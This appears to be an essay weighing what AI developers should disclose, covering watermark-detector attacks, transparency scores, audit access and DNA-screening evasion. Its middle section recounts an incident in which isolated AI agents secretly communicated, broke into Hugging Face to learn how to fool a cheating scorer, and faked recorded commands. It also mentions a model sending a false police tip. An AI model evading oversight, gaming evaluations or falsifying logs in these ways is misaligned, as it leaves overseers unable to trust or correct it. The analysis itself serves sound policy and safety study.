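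Publishing a developer's rules for admitting organisations to a restricted model can lead applicants to improve their security. An organisation that tightens its access controls to join Google DeepMind's Fairwind Program, for instance, becomes a safer partner. Publishing the wording that a filter looks for has no such benefit, because an attacker who learns it can change a few words and remain just as dangerous.

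### Should a watermark detector be public?

A watermark is a hidden pattern showing that a particular company's AI produced a text, picture or recording. In text, a secret key gives each possible next word a random-looking score, and the model slightly favours words with high scores. Someone with the key can recalculate the scores and check whether they are higher than chance would explain.

Google published its method for watermarking text but at first offered its detector only to early testers (Google, *SynthID Detector*). This fits Kerckhoffs's principle if the detector counts as part of the key. In October 2026, however, Google opened the detector to everyone. It checks pictures, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026).

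With a watermark detector, the public could check whether a company's AI made something instead of taking the company's word for it. Attackers could use the detector to check that they had removed a watermark, for instance to pass off AI text as a student's essay. They could also use it to help forge a watermark on text that the company's model never wrote, to blame the company for it.

Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much a detector helps with each. These are the success rates against one common kind of text watermark:

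| Attack | No detector | Detector says yes or no | Detector gives a score for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the mark by rewriting the text | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Remove it by changing 10% of the words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Forge a mark by rewriting the text | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forge it by changing 10% of the words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

Attackers can usually remove this watermark without a detector, by having another model paraphrase the text. A detector that only answers yes or no helps them somewhat, because they can stop rewriting once the mark is gone, but it hardly helps them forge the watermark. A detector that scores each word makes forgery practical. One that gives a single score for the whole text is almost as risky, because an attacker can work out each word's share of the score by changing one word at a time, as with the hidden signs of the simple filter.

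Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* that attackers could exploit detectors that return scores. They published a defence against forgery along with the attack, much as Zellers had wanted. The defence adds random-looking noise to each score. The text determines the noise, so an attacker who submits the same text repeatedly gets the same score and can't average the noise away.

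An attacker can forge watermarked text without access to the detector by taking a text that really is watermarked and changing a few words, such as the year of Alan Turing's birth. In one test, 94% of the altered texts still counted as watermarked. A positive result therefore can't prove that the model wrote every word, whether or not the detector is public.

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise in which the company watermarks text with two keys, publishes a detector for one and keeps the other secret. The model picks at random which key to use for each word, so an untouched text should score about equally on both. Someone who forges a watermark with the public detector raises only the score for the public key, and the company can spot the imbalance.

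The extra check catches careless attackers better than careful ones. With word-by-word scores from the public half, attackers who stopped before the imbalance became too obvious got up to 45% of their forgeries past both of the company's tests. When the detector gave only a yes or no, careful attackers who tried to remove the mark did about as well as they would have without a detector. The extra check also protects the company more than the public, because a reader using the public detector would find the forged mark but get no warning unless the company issued one.

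Regulation in Europe is pushing companies towards public detectors. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code to help companies meet the AI Act's transparency rules. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, companies that sign must give users and researchers, among others, a way to detect their AI's output, usually for free. PYMNTS reported that a draft of the code asked for "confidence scores". Precise scores would be a mistake if the results for text are a guide, though a few broad categories, such as "likely" and "unclear", would probably reveal much less.

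An older case, from around 2000, is more discouraging. The Secure Digital Music Initiative, a music-industry project, let outsiders test altered songs against its watermark detector without telling them how it worked. *Position* (2026), a paper on watermarks for 3D scenes, recounts that access to the detector was often enough for people to evade it, and advises against relying on a public detector where security matters. One important difference from text is that a recording can't be paraphrased. A detector that shows when a watermark is gone helps an attacker more if the watermark is hard to remove without that feedback.

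Google's portal covers these harder-to-paraphrase media, so the reassuring figures for text may not apply to it. But opening the portal probably gave attackers little they lacked. People could already check files through Gemini or OpenAI's website, and the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, says that tools claiming to remove Google's marks were already circulating. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google also bars bulk queries, which should slow down anyone who wants to test thousands of variations.

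For text, the better option on balance is a public detector that answers only yes or no, limits queries, and keeps its key and exact scores secret. This gives readers most of the benefit of detection while withholding the scores, which are what help attackers most.

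## What withholding costs in outside scrutiny and trust

A public watermark detector lets people independently check one kind of claim about an AI company's products, but for most other claims they depend on what the company discloses. A developer that keeps information from attackers usually also keeps it from researchers, customers and journalists, some of whom would have found mistakes. To judge how serious this loss is, it helps to know how much developers withhold and how much of it attackers could use.

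### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that companies build products on, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the developers of these models on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The questions cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and how people use it.

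The most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average score of just under 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Anthropic (46), Google (41) and OpenAI (35) were in the middle.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024. It also mentioned that the criteria had changed, which matters a good deal when comparing the two years. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for.

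The set of companies changed too. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The average score of the nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points, so most of the 17-point drop comes from scoring different companies.

Scores also depend on who prepares the report. Companies that prepared their own scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled, partly because a company can disclose new information in its report. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. One company declined because its staff were too busy. A low score can therefore reflect indifference or lack of time as well as a policy of secrecy.

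Better evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped answering questions they had answered before. In 2024 OpenAI disclosed that Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power, and AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens. In 2025 neither company disclosed the equivalent information about its newer model. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

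Some of these gaps may have narrowed since May 2025, when the scored models were current. Wan and colleagues expected companies to disclose more about training data once the EU's AI Act required a public summary of it.

### How much of the secrecy misuse can explain

If fear of misuse were the main reason for secrecy, companies would disclose the least about whatever is most useful to attackers. The table lists some items that few companies disclosed. The numbers come from Wan and colleagues, and the last two columns are rough judgements.

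| Item | Companies disclosing it, out of 13 | Could an attacker use it? | Other reasons to withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 | No | Test scores might look less impressive |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests of safeguards | 0 | Yes, to find attacks that work | The tests might look weak |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests of risks | 1 | Sometimes, for instance if the prompts concern weapons | Lawsuits |
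| Sources of licensed data | 1 | Slightly, to plant harmful text | Contracts and competition |
| Energy and water used in training | 2 | Hardly | Reputation |
| Cost of building the model | 2 | No | Competition |
| Organisation chart | 3 | Yes, to choose which employees to deceive or bribe | Rivals might recruit the staff |
| How well the safeguards work | 3 | Slightly | Lawsuits and embarrassment |
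| Amount of training data | 5 | No | Copyright claims and competition |

Preventing misuse is a good reason to withhold the prompts that test a model's safeguards, and a reasonable one to withhold the organisation chart. It is a weak reason to withhold cost, energy use or the amount of training data. Withholding how much the training data overlaps with test questions is particularly hard to defend on security grounds. Customers need this figure to judge how far a model's scores reflect real ability, and no company disclosed it.

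Companies were more forthcoming about how they protect their weights from theft, a subject that really is sensitive. Eight of the 13 described their protections, including Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for withholding other information. They evidently found a level of detail that informs the public without showing thieves how to steal the weights.

Google gave more specific reasons than most for withholding information. It declined to say how much computing power it had used, saying that the figure, combined with others, could reveal trade secrets and "help bad actors triangulate even more specifics of our approach". Facts that are harmless separately can be revealing together, but those able to use the combined information are mostly rival developers and wealthy governments.

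Google also withheld details of its training data because attackers might plant harmful text in the sources. That is a real danger, but most developers are known to collect text from the public web, so attackers already know roughly where to start.

Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the 100 questions. It said the information was proprietary and that secrecy would "protect competitive advantages and intellectual property", and it didn't mention misuse.

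Legal risk probably explains much of the rest. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, and a developer that lists its sources makes similar cases easier to bring. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing a model's risks could also invite lawsuits from customers. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their models. An attacker choosing a model would be at least as interested in the capability results as in the risk results.

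DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba are the clearest evidence that other motives matter. They scored only 32, 31 and 26, even though they release their models' weights, which are what attackers would find most useful. Fear of misuse can hardly explain their silence about their data and energy use. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, more than double the average of those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build on it, so they have more reason to ask questions.

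IBM's score of 95 is not a fair target for every developer. IBM put the cost of its model at $10 million, which is tiny by the standards of the leading developers, and a full description of a weak model is less dangerous than one of a strong model. But this affects only some of the questions, since a figure for energy use, for example, is no more useful to an attacker when the model is more capable.

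### What auditors can learn from outputs

Outsiders can find out some of what a company won't tell them by testing its model. How much they can find out depends on their access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to any input | Run sets of test questions and look for jailbreaks |
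| Grey-box | Some internal figures, such as the probability of each possible next word | Use the figures to guide the search for failures |
| White-box | The weights and everything calculated from them | Use gradients to find failures, study the inner workings, train the model further |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, data and the developer's own test results | Trace failures to their causes and choose better tests |

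Black-box access is enough to prove that a failure exists. An auditor who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent has shown that its safeguards failed, without seeing its weights. An auditor can also estimate how often a model fails on typical requests by testing a large sample of them.

Proving that a model has no serious failure is much harder. For example, someone might have planted a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. If the trigger is four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are $10^{16}$ possible triggers, and an auditor who tried a million a day would need about 27 million years to test them all. An auditor with the weights could search more cleverly but might still miss the backdoor.

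Outputs also don't show why a model won't answer a question. A model that won't answer questions about growing a virus may lack the information, or it may have been trained to withhold it. The difference matters if someone steals the weights and trains the refusals away. An auditor who can train the model further can remove the refusals first and see what the model is able to answer. An auditor who sees only outputs also may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request, and so can't tell how much depends on the filter.

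Black-box results are also unreliable if the developer knew the auditor's questions in advance. Casper and colleagues add that outputs alone are a poor basis for explaining a model's decisions, and that people affected by those decisions sometimes have a legal right to an explanation.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for black-box audits, arguing that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. Such audits test the actual system that people use, work whatever is inside it, and carry fewer risks than audits with stronger access. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues that black-box access is insufficient, since it can still be necessary.

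The kind of access an auditor needs depends on the claim. An auditor can check "The chatbot refuses these 500 requests" from outputs alone, though the claim may stop being true when the company next updates the chatbot. Checking "This model couldn't help anyone make a weapon" requires far more than outputs.

Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis they like on a model but can't copy its weights. By their account, this allows every white-box technique they list. If so, a good audit could add fairly little security risk. They may be somewhat optimistic about this, and several of them worked for Apollo Research, whose business is testing models and which would benefit from better access. But their proposal that auditors should always state what access they had is hard to object to, because "independent experts found no serious problems" could otherwise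 describe either an afternoon of chatting with the model or a month of access to its weights.

### Legal protection for outside researchers

Many researchers test models without the developer's invitation, as ordinary customers bound by the terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of leading companies prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws. For example, to test whether a model will write hate speech, a researcher has to request it, which the terms forbid. The company can then sue the researcher or close the account, which also ends any other research that relied on it.

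According to Longpre and colleagues, companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They say that, as a result, some researchers study tamer flaws than they would like to, or wait for someone else to go first. Others share their findings only with friends, which leaves the public and other researchers uninformed. These observations come from informal conversations among the 23 contributors and their colleagues, so they don't show how common the problem is. That would be hard to measure anyway, because there is little record of research that people were afraid to do.

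Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to protect those researchers' accounts. A company could do the second by letting universities or non-profits vouch for researchers, or by explaining each suspension and offering a proper appeal.

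The legal promise would do little to help attackers who pretended to be researchers, because terms of service don't deter criminals and the promise wouldn't cover anyone who used the findings to cause harm.

The objection is stronger against the technical promise, because closing accounts is one of the few ways to stop an attacker who needs many attempts. Vouching reduces this risk but favours people at well-known institutions. Appeals seem safer, since the company could still suspend an account immediately and restore it a few days later if the owner turned out to be a researcher.

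Security researchers already have some protection of this kind. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy covers only criminal charges, so a company can still sue researchers or close their accounts. It is also limited to research on security flaws, and a chatbot's racist answer may not count as one. In a 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and a larger group also asked for standard reports of AI flaws and a system for passing them to every affected developer.

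Companies run access programmes for selected researchers. Longpre and colleagues consider these a poor substitute, partly because researchers have the impression that knowing somebody at the company helps them get in. Selected researchers may also hold back criticism to keep their access, even if nobody asks them to.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when many of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI and independent researchers published separate findings on 26 August, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

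The outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to one of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

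This access let the investigators explain things that nobody could have learned by testing a public model. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI initially reported that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to a test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

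The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for a way to fool it. They were wrong, and could have got full marks by submitting the answers. Locking up the solutions more securely would not have removed their reason to attack, which was to avoid being disqualified.

METR could also check whether it had seen enough transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted in a draft that this set had gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and gave it 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The investigators then traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this sample that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message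 board. An outsider limited to what the company chose to hand over couldn't have made this estimate.

METR couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems itself. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the period to be investigated, which ended on 13 July. The scope excluded the agents' later compromise of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigation therefore only partly addresses whether this could happen again.

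The material was also too long for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was one of the two that had taken part in the break-in, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also faked some of the recorded commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts. Most of METR's doubts about its own findings came from problems like these, which more openness from OpenAI would not have solved.

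OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report, and removed some figures. The stated reason for these cuts was intellectual property. Concern about misuse may have contributed to another omission, the names of some outside services that nobody had publicly connected with the incident.

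METR relies on good relationships with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. It says this affected some judgement calls about drafting and redaction, which is a reason to trust the report's facts more than its tone, though METR stands by its conclusions.

A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The NTSB is the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and airlines don't choose the questions it investigates. The commenter suggested that the law should require such access after sufficiently serious incidents. Such an investigation would be more independent but probably much slower. METR published its findings about six weeks after the attack, when other developers could still use them to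 check their own systems. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that companies log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

### Why silence is hard to read

When a company says nothing, outsiders have to guess the reason. Economists have a well-known argument that they should assume the worst.

In a simple example, 100 firms sell products that range evenly in quality from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost. If every firm stays silent, customers assume an average quality of 50, so the firms above 50 do better by disclosing. The firms still silent now average 25, so those above 25 have a reason to disclose too. This continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing.

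The argument fails if some firms have a legitimate reason for staying silent. Ronald Dye showed this in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), using a model where investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report. The same mathematics applies if some firms can't disclose for security reasons.

Let $p$ be the share of firms that truly can't disclose, whatever their quality. Of the others, those with quality below some level $t$ stay silent. It is simplest to measure quality from 0 to 1. A firm exactly at $t$ gains nothing either way, so $t$ must equal the average quality of all the silent firms:

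$$t = \frac{p \cdot \frac{1}{2} + (1-p)\,t \cdot \frac{t}{2}}{p + (1-p)\,t}$$

The first term on top represents the firms with an excuse, which average ½. The second represents those without one, which range from 0 to $t$ and so average $t/2$. The solution is

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{p}}{1+\sqrt{p}}$$

For 100 firms, this gives:

| Firms that can't disclose | Share of the others that stay silent | Firms silent without an excuse | All silent firms |
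|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The worst 9% | 9 | 10 |
| 20 | The worst 31% | 25 | 45 |
| 50 | The worst 41% | 21 | 71 |

Even when few firms have a good reason for secrecy, many more can use that reason as an excuse. For example, if one firm in 100 has a good reason, nine others can falsely claim the same one.

Customers underrate firms with a real excuse for silence because they can't distinguish them from firms that are hiding something. When 20 firms have a real excuse and 25 are hiding something, customers rate every silent firm at about 31 out of 100, although the first group averages 50 and the second about 15. An AI company with a sound security reason for silence should therefore want a way to prove it, such as showing the withheld material to an auditor the public trusts.

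Dye's model is too simple for AI in some respects. It assumes that outsiders can verify whatever a firm discloses, but black-box tests often don't let them. It also assumes that having an excuse for withholding is unrelated to quality, but companies with the most capable models probably have good excuses more often.

Real people may also be less suspicious than the model's customers. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some participants could reveal or hide a number that others had to guess. The guessers weren't suspicious enough when a number was hidden and tended to guess too high, so participants benefited from hiding low numbers.

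The transparency index suggests that something similar happens with AI. Attackers have little use for figures on energy, water or carbon emissions, so almost no company has a security reason to withhold them. In theory nearly all should disclose them, but ten of the 13 companies disclosed none. Apparently, either customers don't punish this silence much or companies have other reasons to keep quiet that outweigh the punishment.

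The problem gets worse when a company cites "security" for everything it withholds. Perhaps half of all developers have a good reason to withhold the prompts used in a weapons test, but almost none have a good reason to withhold the cost of training. If a company explains each omission separately, outsiders can judge how suspicious to be of each one.

### Being trusted and deserving to be

A company deserves trust if its systems are reasonably safe and its statements about them are true. People may trust it for other reasons, such as a friendly product or a polished report.

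This makes the effects of disclosure on trust easy to misread. Suppose 60% of people trust each of two companies, and both publish their test results. Trust in the company with good results rises to 80%, and trust in the one with bad results falls to 40%. The average is still 60%, so a researcher who looked only at the average might conclude that disclosure had no effect, even though people's trust now better matches the results. If trust had risen in both companies, the disclosure would have misled people about the one with bad results.

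There seems to be little direct evidence on how the public reacts to safety information about AI. The closest experiments tested explanations of how an algorithm works, and their results were mixed. René Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied an online course in which an algorithm adjusted the grades students gave each other. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, but a short explanation of the procedure prevented this. Giving them more detail, including the original grades, removed the benefit.

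In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model. People who could see how the model worked didn't follow its advice more closely, and they were worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, perhaps because they had too much to look at. If long technical reports have the same effect, ordinary readers may gain little from reading them, and would do better to rely on specialists who can read them properly.

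Specialists notice when an AI company leaves out information. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the release of a new model because it had fallen short in safety tests, and several academics responded in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. They welcomed the decision, but Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted a way to find out how the company had reached it. He also noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by a model staying within its scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said that the information released didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. The academics approved of OpenAI's decision, but its admission of failure gave them little confidence in its process. These are only a few experts' opinions, and they are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

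Companies can also disclose information privately. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, and argues that it can't produce trust and accountability without public transparency. The report measures how well 13 developers publicly document their models' effects, including whether they report incidents (AIhub, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026). Private disclosure can still make a company more trustworthy, because a regulator who reads about a fault may be able to require a repair. But the public can't know that this has happened, so it has no new reason to trust the company.

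Reporting an incident can damage a company's reputation even when the incident did little harm. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In July one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two months it took to detect and report it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

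The police needed to know that the tip was false, and they could be trusted with the details, so fear of misuse could hardly have justified keeping this from them. But the complaint combines slow detection with slow disclosure. Anthropic couldn't report the incident before noticing it, so if noticing it took most of the two months, the remedy is better monitoring. If Anthropic knew early and hesitated, it needs a deadline for telling those affected.

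The police had a fair complaint, but the public might never have learned about a tip in a spam folder if Anthropic had kept quiet. Other companies may decide they are better off hiding such incidents than admitting them, unless the penalty is much heavier when someone else discovers one first.

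## Ways of disclosing part, or disclosing to some

Anthropic could have told only the Philadelphia police about the false tip. A developer can limit disclosure by choosing who learns something, how much they learn and when. These choices protect different things and can fail in different ways.

### Partial measures and how they fail

Delaying disclosure protects people who need time to install a fix or look for their own weaknesses. It fails if attackers discover the withheld information themselves in the meantime, or if nobody uses the time. Without a deadline, the delay can become permanent.

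Redaction means publishing a document with some passages removed. It can withhold a single dangerous detail, such as the prompt that got past a filter, and still give readers the rest. But the developer chooses what to remove, and readers can't tell whether a redacted passage contained dangerous instructions or an embarrassing test result. If the developer removes too much, readers also can't check what is left.

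A developer can also give the full information to vetted recipients. This fails if a recipient leaks it, an applicant lies, or someone who needs the information is left out. Vetting is better at stopping strangers than insiders. The FBI concluded that the person who posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001 was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who would have passed almost any check on affiliation.

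Structured access, as with Mythos 5.2 and the Fairwind Program, restricts what people can do with a model, regardless of what they know about it. The developer can cut off anyone who misuses the model, but only if it notices the misuse.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes applying the idea to individual questions. A filter usually has to judge a question about growing a virus from the conversation alone, and an attacker can falsely claim to work on vaccines. The system would instead detect such grey-zone questions and rely on something harder to fake, such as an ID check or an institutional affiliation. This would probably let more biologists get answers, but the title overstates the benefit, because attackers can steal logins and the system may refuse capable researchers just because they have no institution.

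Developers and scientists can restrict data in the same way. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, favours tiered access to the large biological datasets that will train future models, with stronger protection for riskier data. It regards how much data these controls should cover as an open question. Controls limited to data about human pathogens may leave attackers other options, but much broader controls will hinder ordinary medical research.

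Confidential reports to a regulator keep details from attackers and competitors while informing someone who may be able to act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, gives an example from aviation. NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, so a pilot can admit a mistake without reporting it directly to the agency that licenses pilots. Confidential reporting fails if the regulator has too few people to read the reports or if someone steals them. The public also can't easily tell whether anyone acted on the reports.

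### The DNA-screening case

One case from biology used nearly all of these measures. Scientists usually order the DNA for a protein they want to study from a company, and many of these companies screen orders with software that looks for genes for toxins or from dangerous viruses. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins in ways that the software often missed. The redesigned proteins might still work like the originals, but nobody made any to test this.

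Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft found the problem while preparing an example for a workshop. They used freely available tools to produce thousands of versions of ricin, a poison from castor beans, and nearly all got past the screening at the companies that tested them. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council brought the draft paper to the workshop and advised Horvitz not to distribute it.

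The team then set up its own computer emergency response team, modelled on those in cybersecurity. In a podcast by Microsoft Research, four of the people involved described what happened:

| When | What the team did | Who knew afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Found the flaw | The team, a few DNA companies and some US officials |
| A week or two later | Got a first fix into the main screening programs | The makers of those programs as well |
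| Until mid-2024 | Tested the fixes on versions of 72 proteins | A larger team, still in confidence |
| About July 2024 | Told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium how to get the updated software | A trade group that now has over 40 members in 10 countries |
| December 2024 | Posted a preprint with much of the data left out | Everyone, in outline |
| 2 October 2025 | Published in *Science* | Everyone, in more detail, and approved applicants in full |

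The wider industry therefore learned of the flaw about nine months after its discovery, and the public after 14 months. Fixing it took little of that time. Wittmann said the team wrote the paper within a month, expanded it within two, and then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what to publish.

Before the fix, detection varied widely among the four programs tested. Two did fairly well, one had mixed results and one missed most of the redesigned proteins, according to an account reproduced in Schneier's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one program flagged only about 23%. After the updates, average detection was 72%, and the programs caught nearly all of the most hazardous designs.

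The 72% is less worrying than it sounds. Many of the designs probably wouldn't fold into the right shape to be poisonous, and the programs generally didn't flag these before or after the fix. "Nearly all of the most hazardous" is the more useful result, but it depends on computer predictions of which designs are hazardous.

*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz told *The Tech* that the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it. The journal's objection was also reasonable, since other scientists can't correct a result they can't repeat.

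The researchers let a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), decide who has a legitimate need for the withheld material, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). The material is divided into three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the software caught, and the code.

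Applicants need a reason for their request, and either a link to a recognisable institution or a good explanation of why they have none. IBBIS gives anyone it rejects its reasons and a chance to reply. Some AI companies have offered less to researchers whose accounts they suspended. The arrangement has no end date, so it will need continued funding and staff, and Horvitz gave IBBIS an endowment for this purpose.

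The tiers seem to have made the public paper more open. It includes much that the preprint left out, partly because the team had assessed how much each kind of data would add to what an attacker could already do with free tools. Jacob Beal, who worked on the fix, told Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* that there was no point in building a door behind people who were already in the room. This is another appeal to counterfactual possession. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said that other biologists found the argument more convincing once they could see data.

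It is hard to say how much misuse the secrecy prevented. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the DNA companies, told NPR that his company had referred orders to the police fewer than five times in ten years. He thought the number of people trying to misuse the technology might be close to zero. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and a company can only refer the orders it notices. But if he is right, the secrecy protected against very few people, and the delay probably did little harm either. Some suppliers don't screen orders at all, so no warning, private or public, would have got them to install the fix.

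The fix has lasted so far. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues gave the four programs a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026). Two passed without further changes, and the other two did better after an upgrade. They expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, and they have again let IBBIS control access to the data.

### When to tell only the defenders

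The DNA team disclosed its discovery only to the defenders who could fix the problem. The invented example can show when this is better than publishing. Without publication, attackers cause 100 units of harm. Publishing a software flaw raises this to 145, but a patch then removes 72% of that, which leaves about 41.

If the finder tells only the people who can write the patch, the extra 45 units never arise. Let $r$ be the share of harm that the defenders remove when only they know. Telling them privately is better if

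$$100\,(1-r) < 40.6, \quad \text{so} \quad r > 0.594$$

Defenders who remove more than about 59% of the original 100 therefore do better in private than defenders who remove 72% in public. Whether they reach 59% depends on what secrecy does to their work:

| | Chance of a patch | Users who install it | Harm removed | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 90% | 80% | 72% | 41 of 145 |
| Tell the maker, and updates install themselves | 90% | 80% | 72% | 28 of 100 |
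| Tell the maker, but users see no urgency | 90% | 70% | 63% | 37 of 100 |
| The same, and the maker also puts off the work | 80% | 70% | 56% | 44 of 100 |

The danger in the last row is realistic, because Arora and colleagues found that companies were more likely to release a fix once a flaw was public. Secrets also leak, and if there is a 20% chance that attackers get the information anyway, the starting harm averages 109 instead of 100, and defenders need to remove about 63%.

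However, the figure of 41 makes publication look better than it is, because it leaves out the harm that attackers do between the announcement and the patch. The finder can avoid much of that harm by telling the maker first and the public later.

The DNA case resembles the second row. Only a few screening programs needed fixing, the team could reach many of the suppliers through one trade group, and the suppliers wanted to cooperate. A jailbreak on a hosted model is similar, but if people have already downloaded the weights, a private report to the developer protects only those who keep using the developer's own service.

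### What the law requires in December 2026

Developers make some of these choices under legal rules. The most important for the leading companies are two American state laws and a European code.

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The governor of New York signed the final version of that state's equivalent, the RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The New York law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations and doesn't cover companies that only build products on someone else's model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). California uses the same threshold.

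The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models.

| | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must publish | A report on each new frontier model. Large developers also publish their safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk | Summaries of the safety framework and of the report on each model, where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
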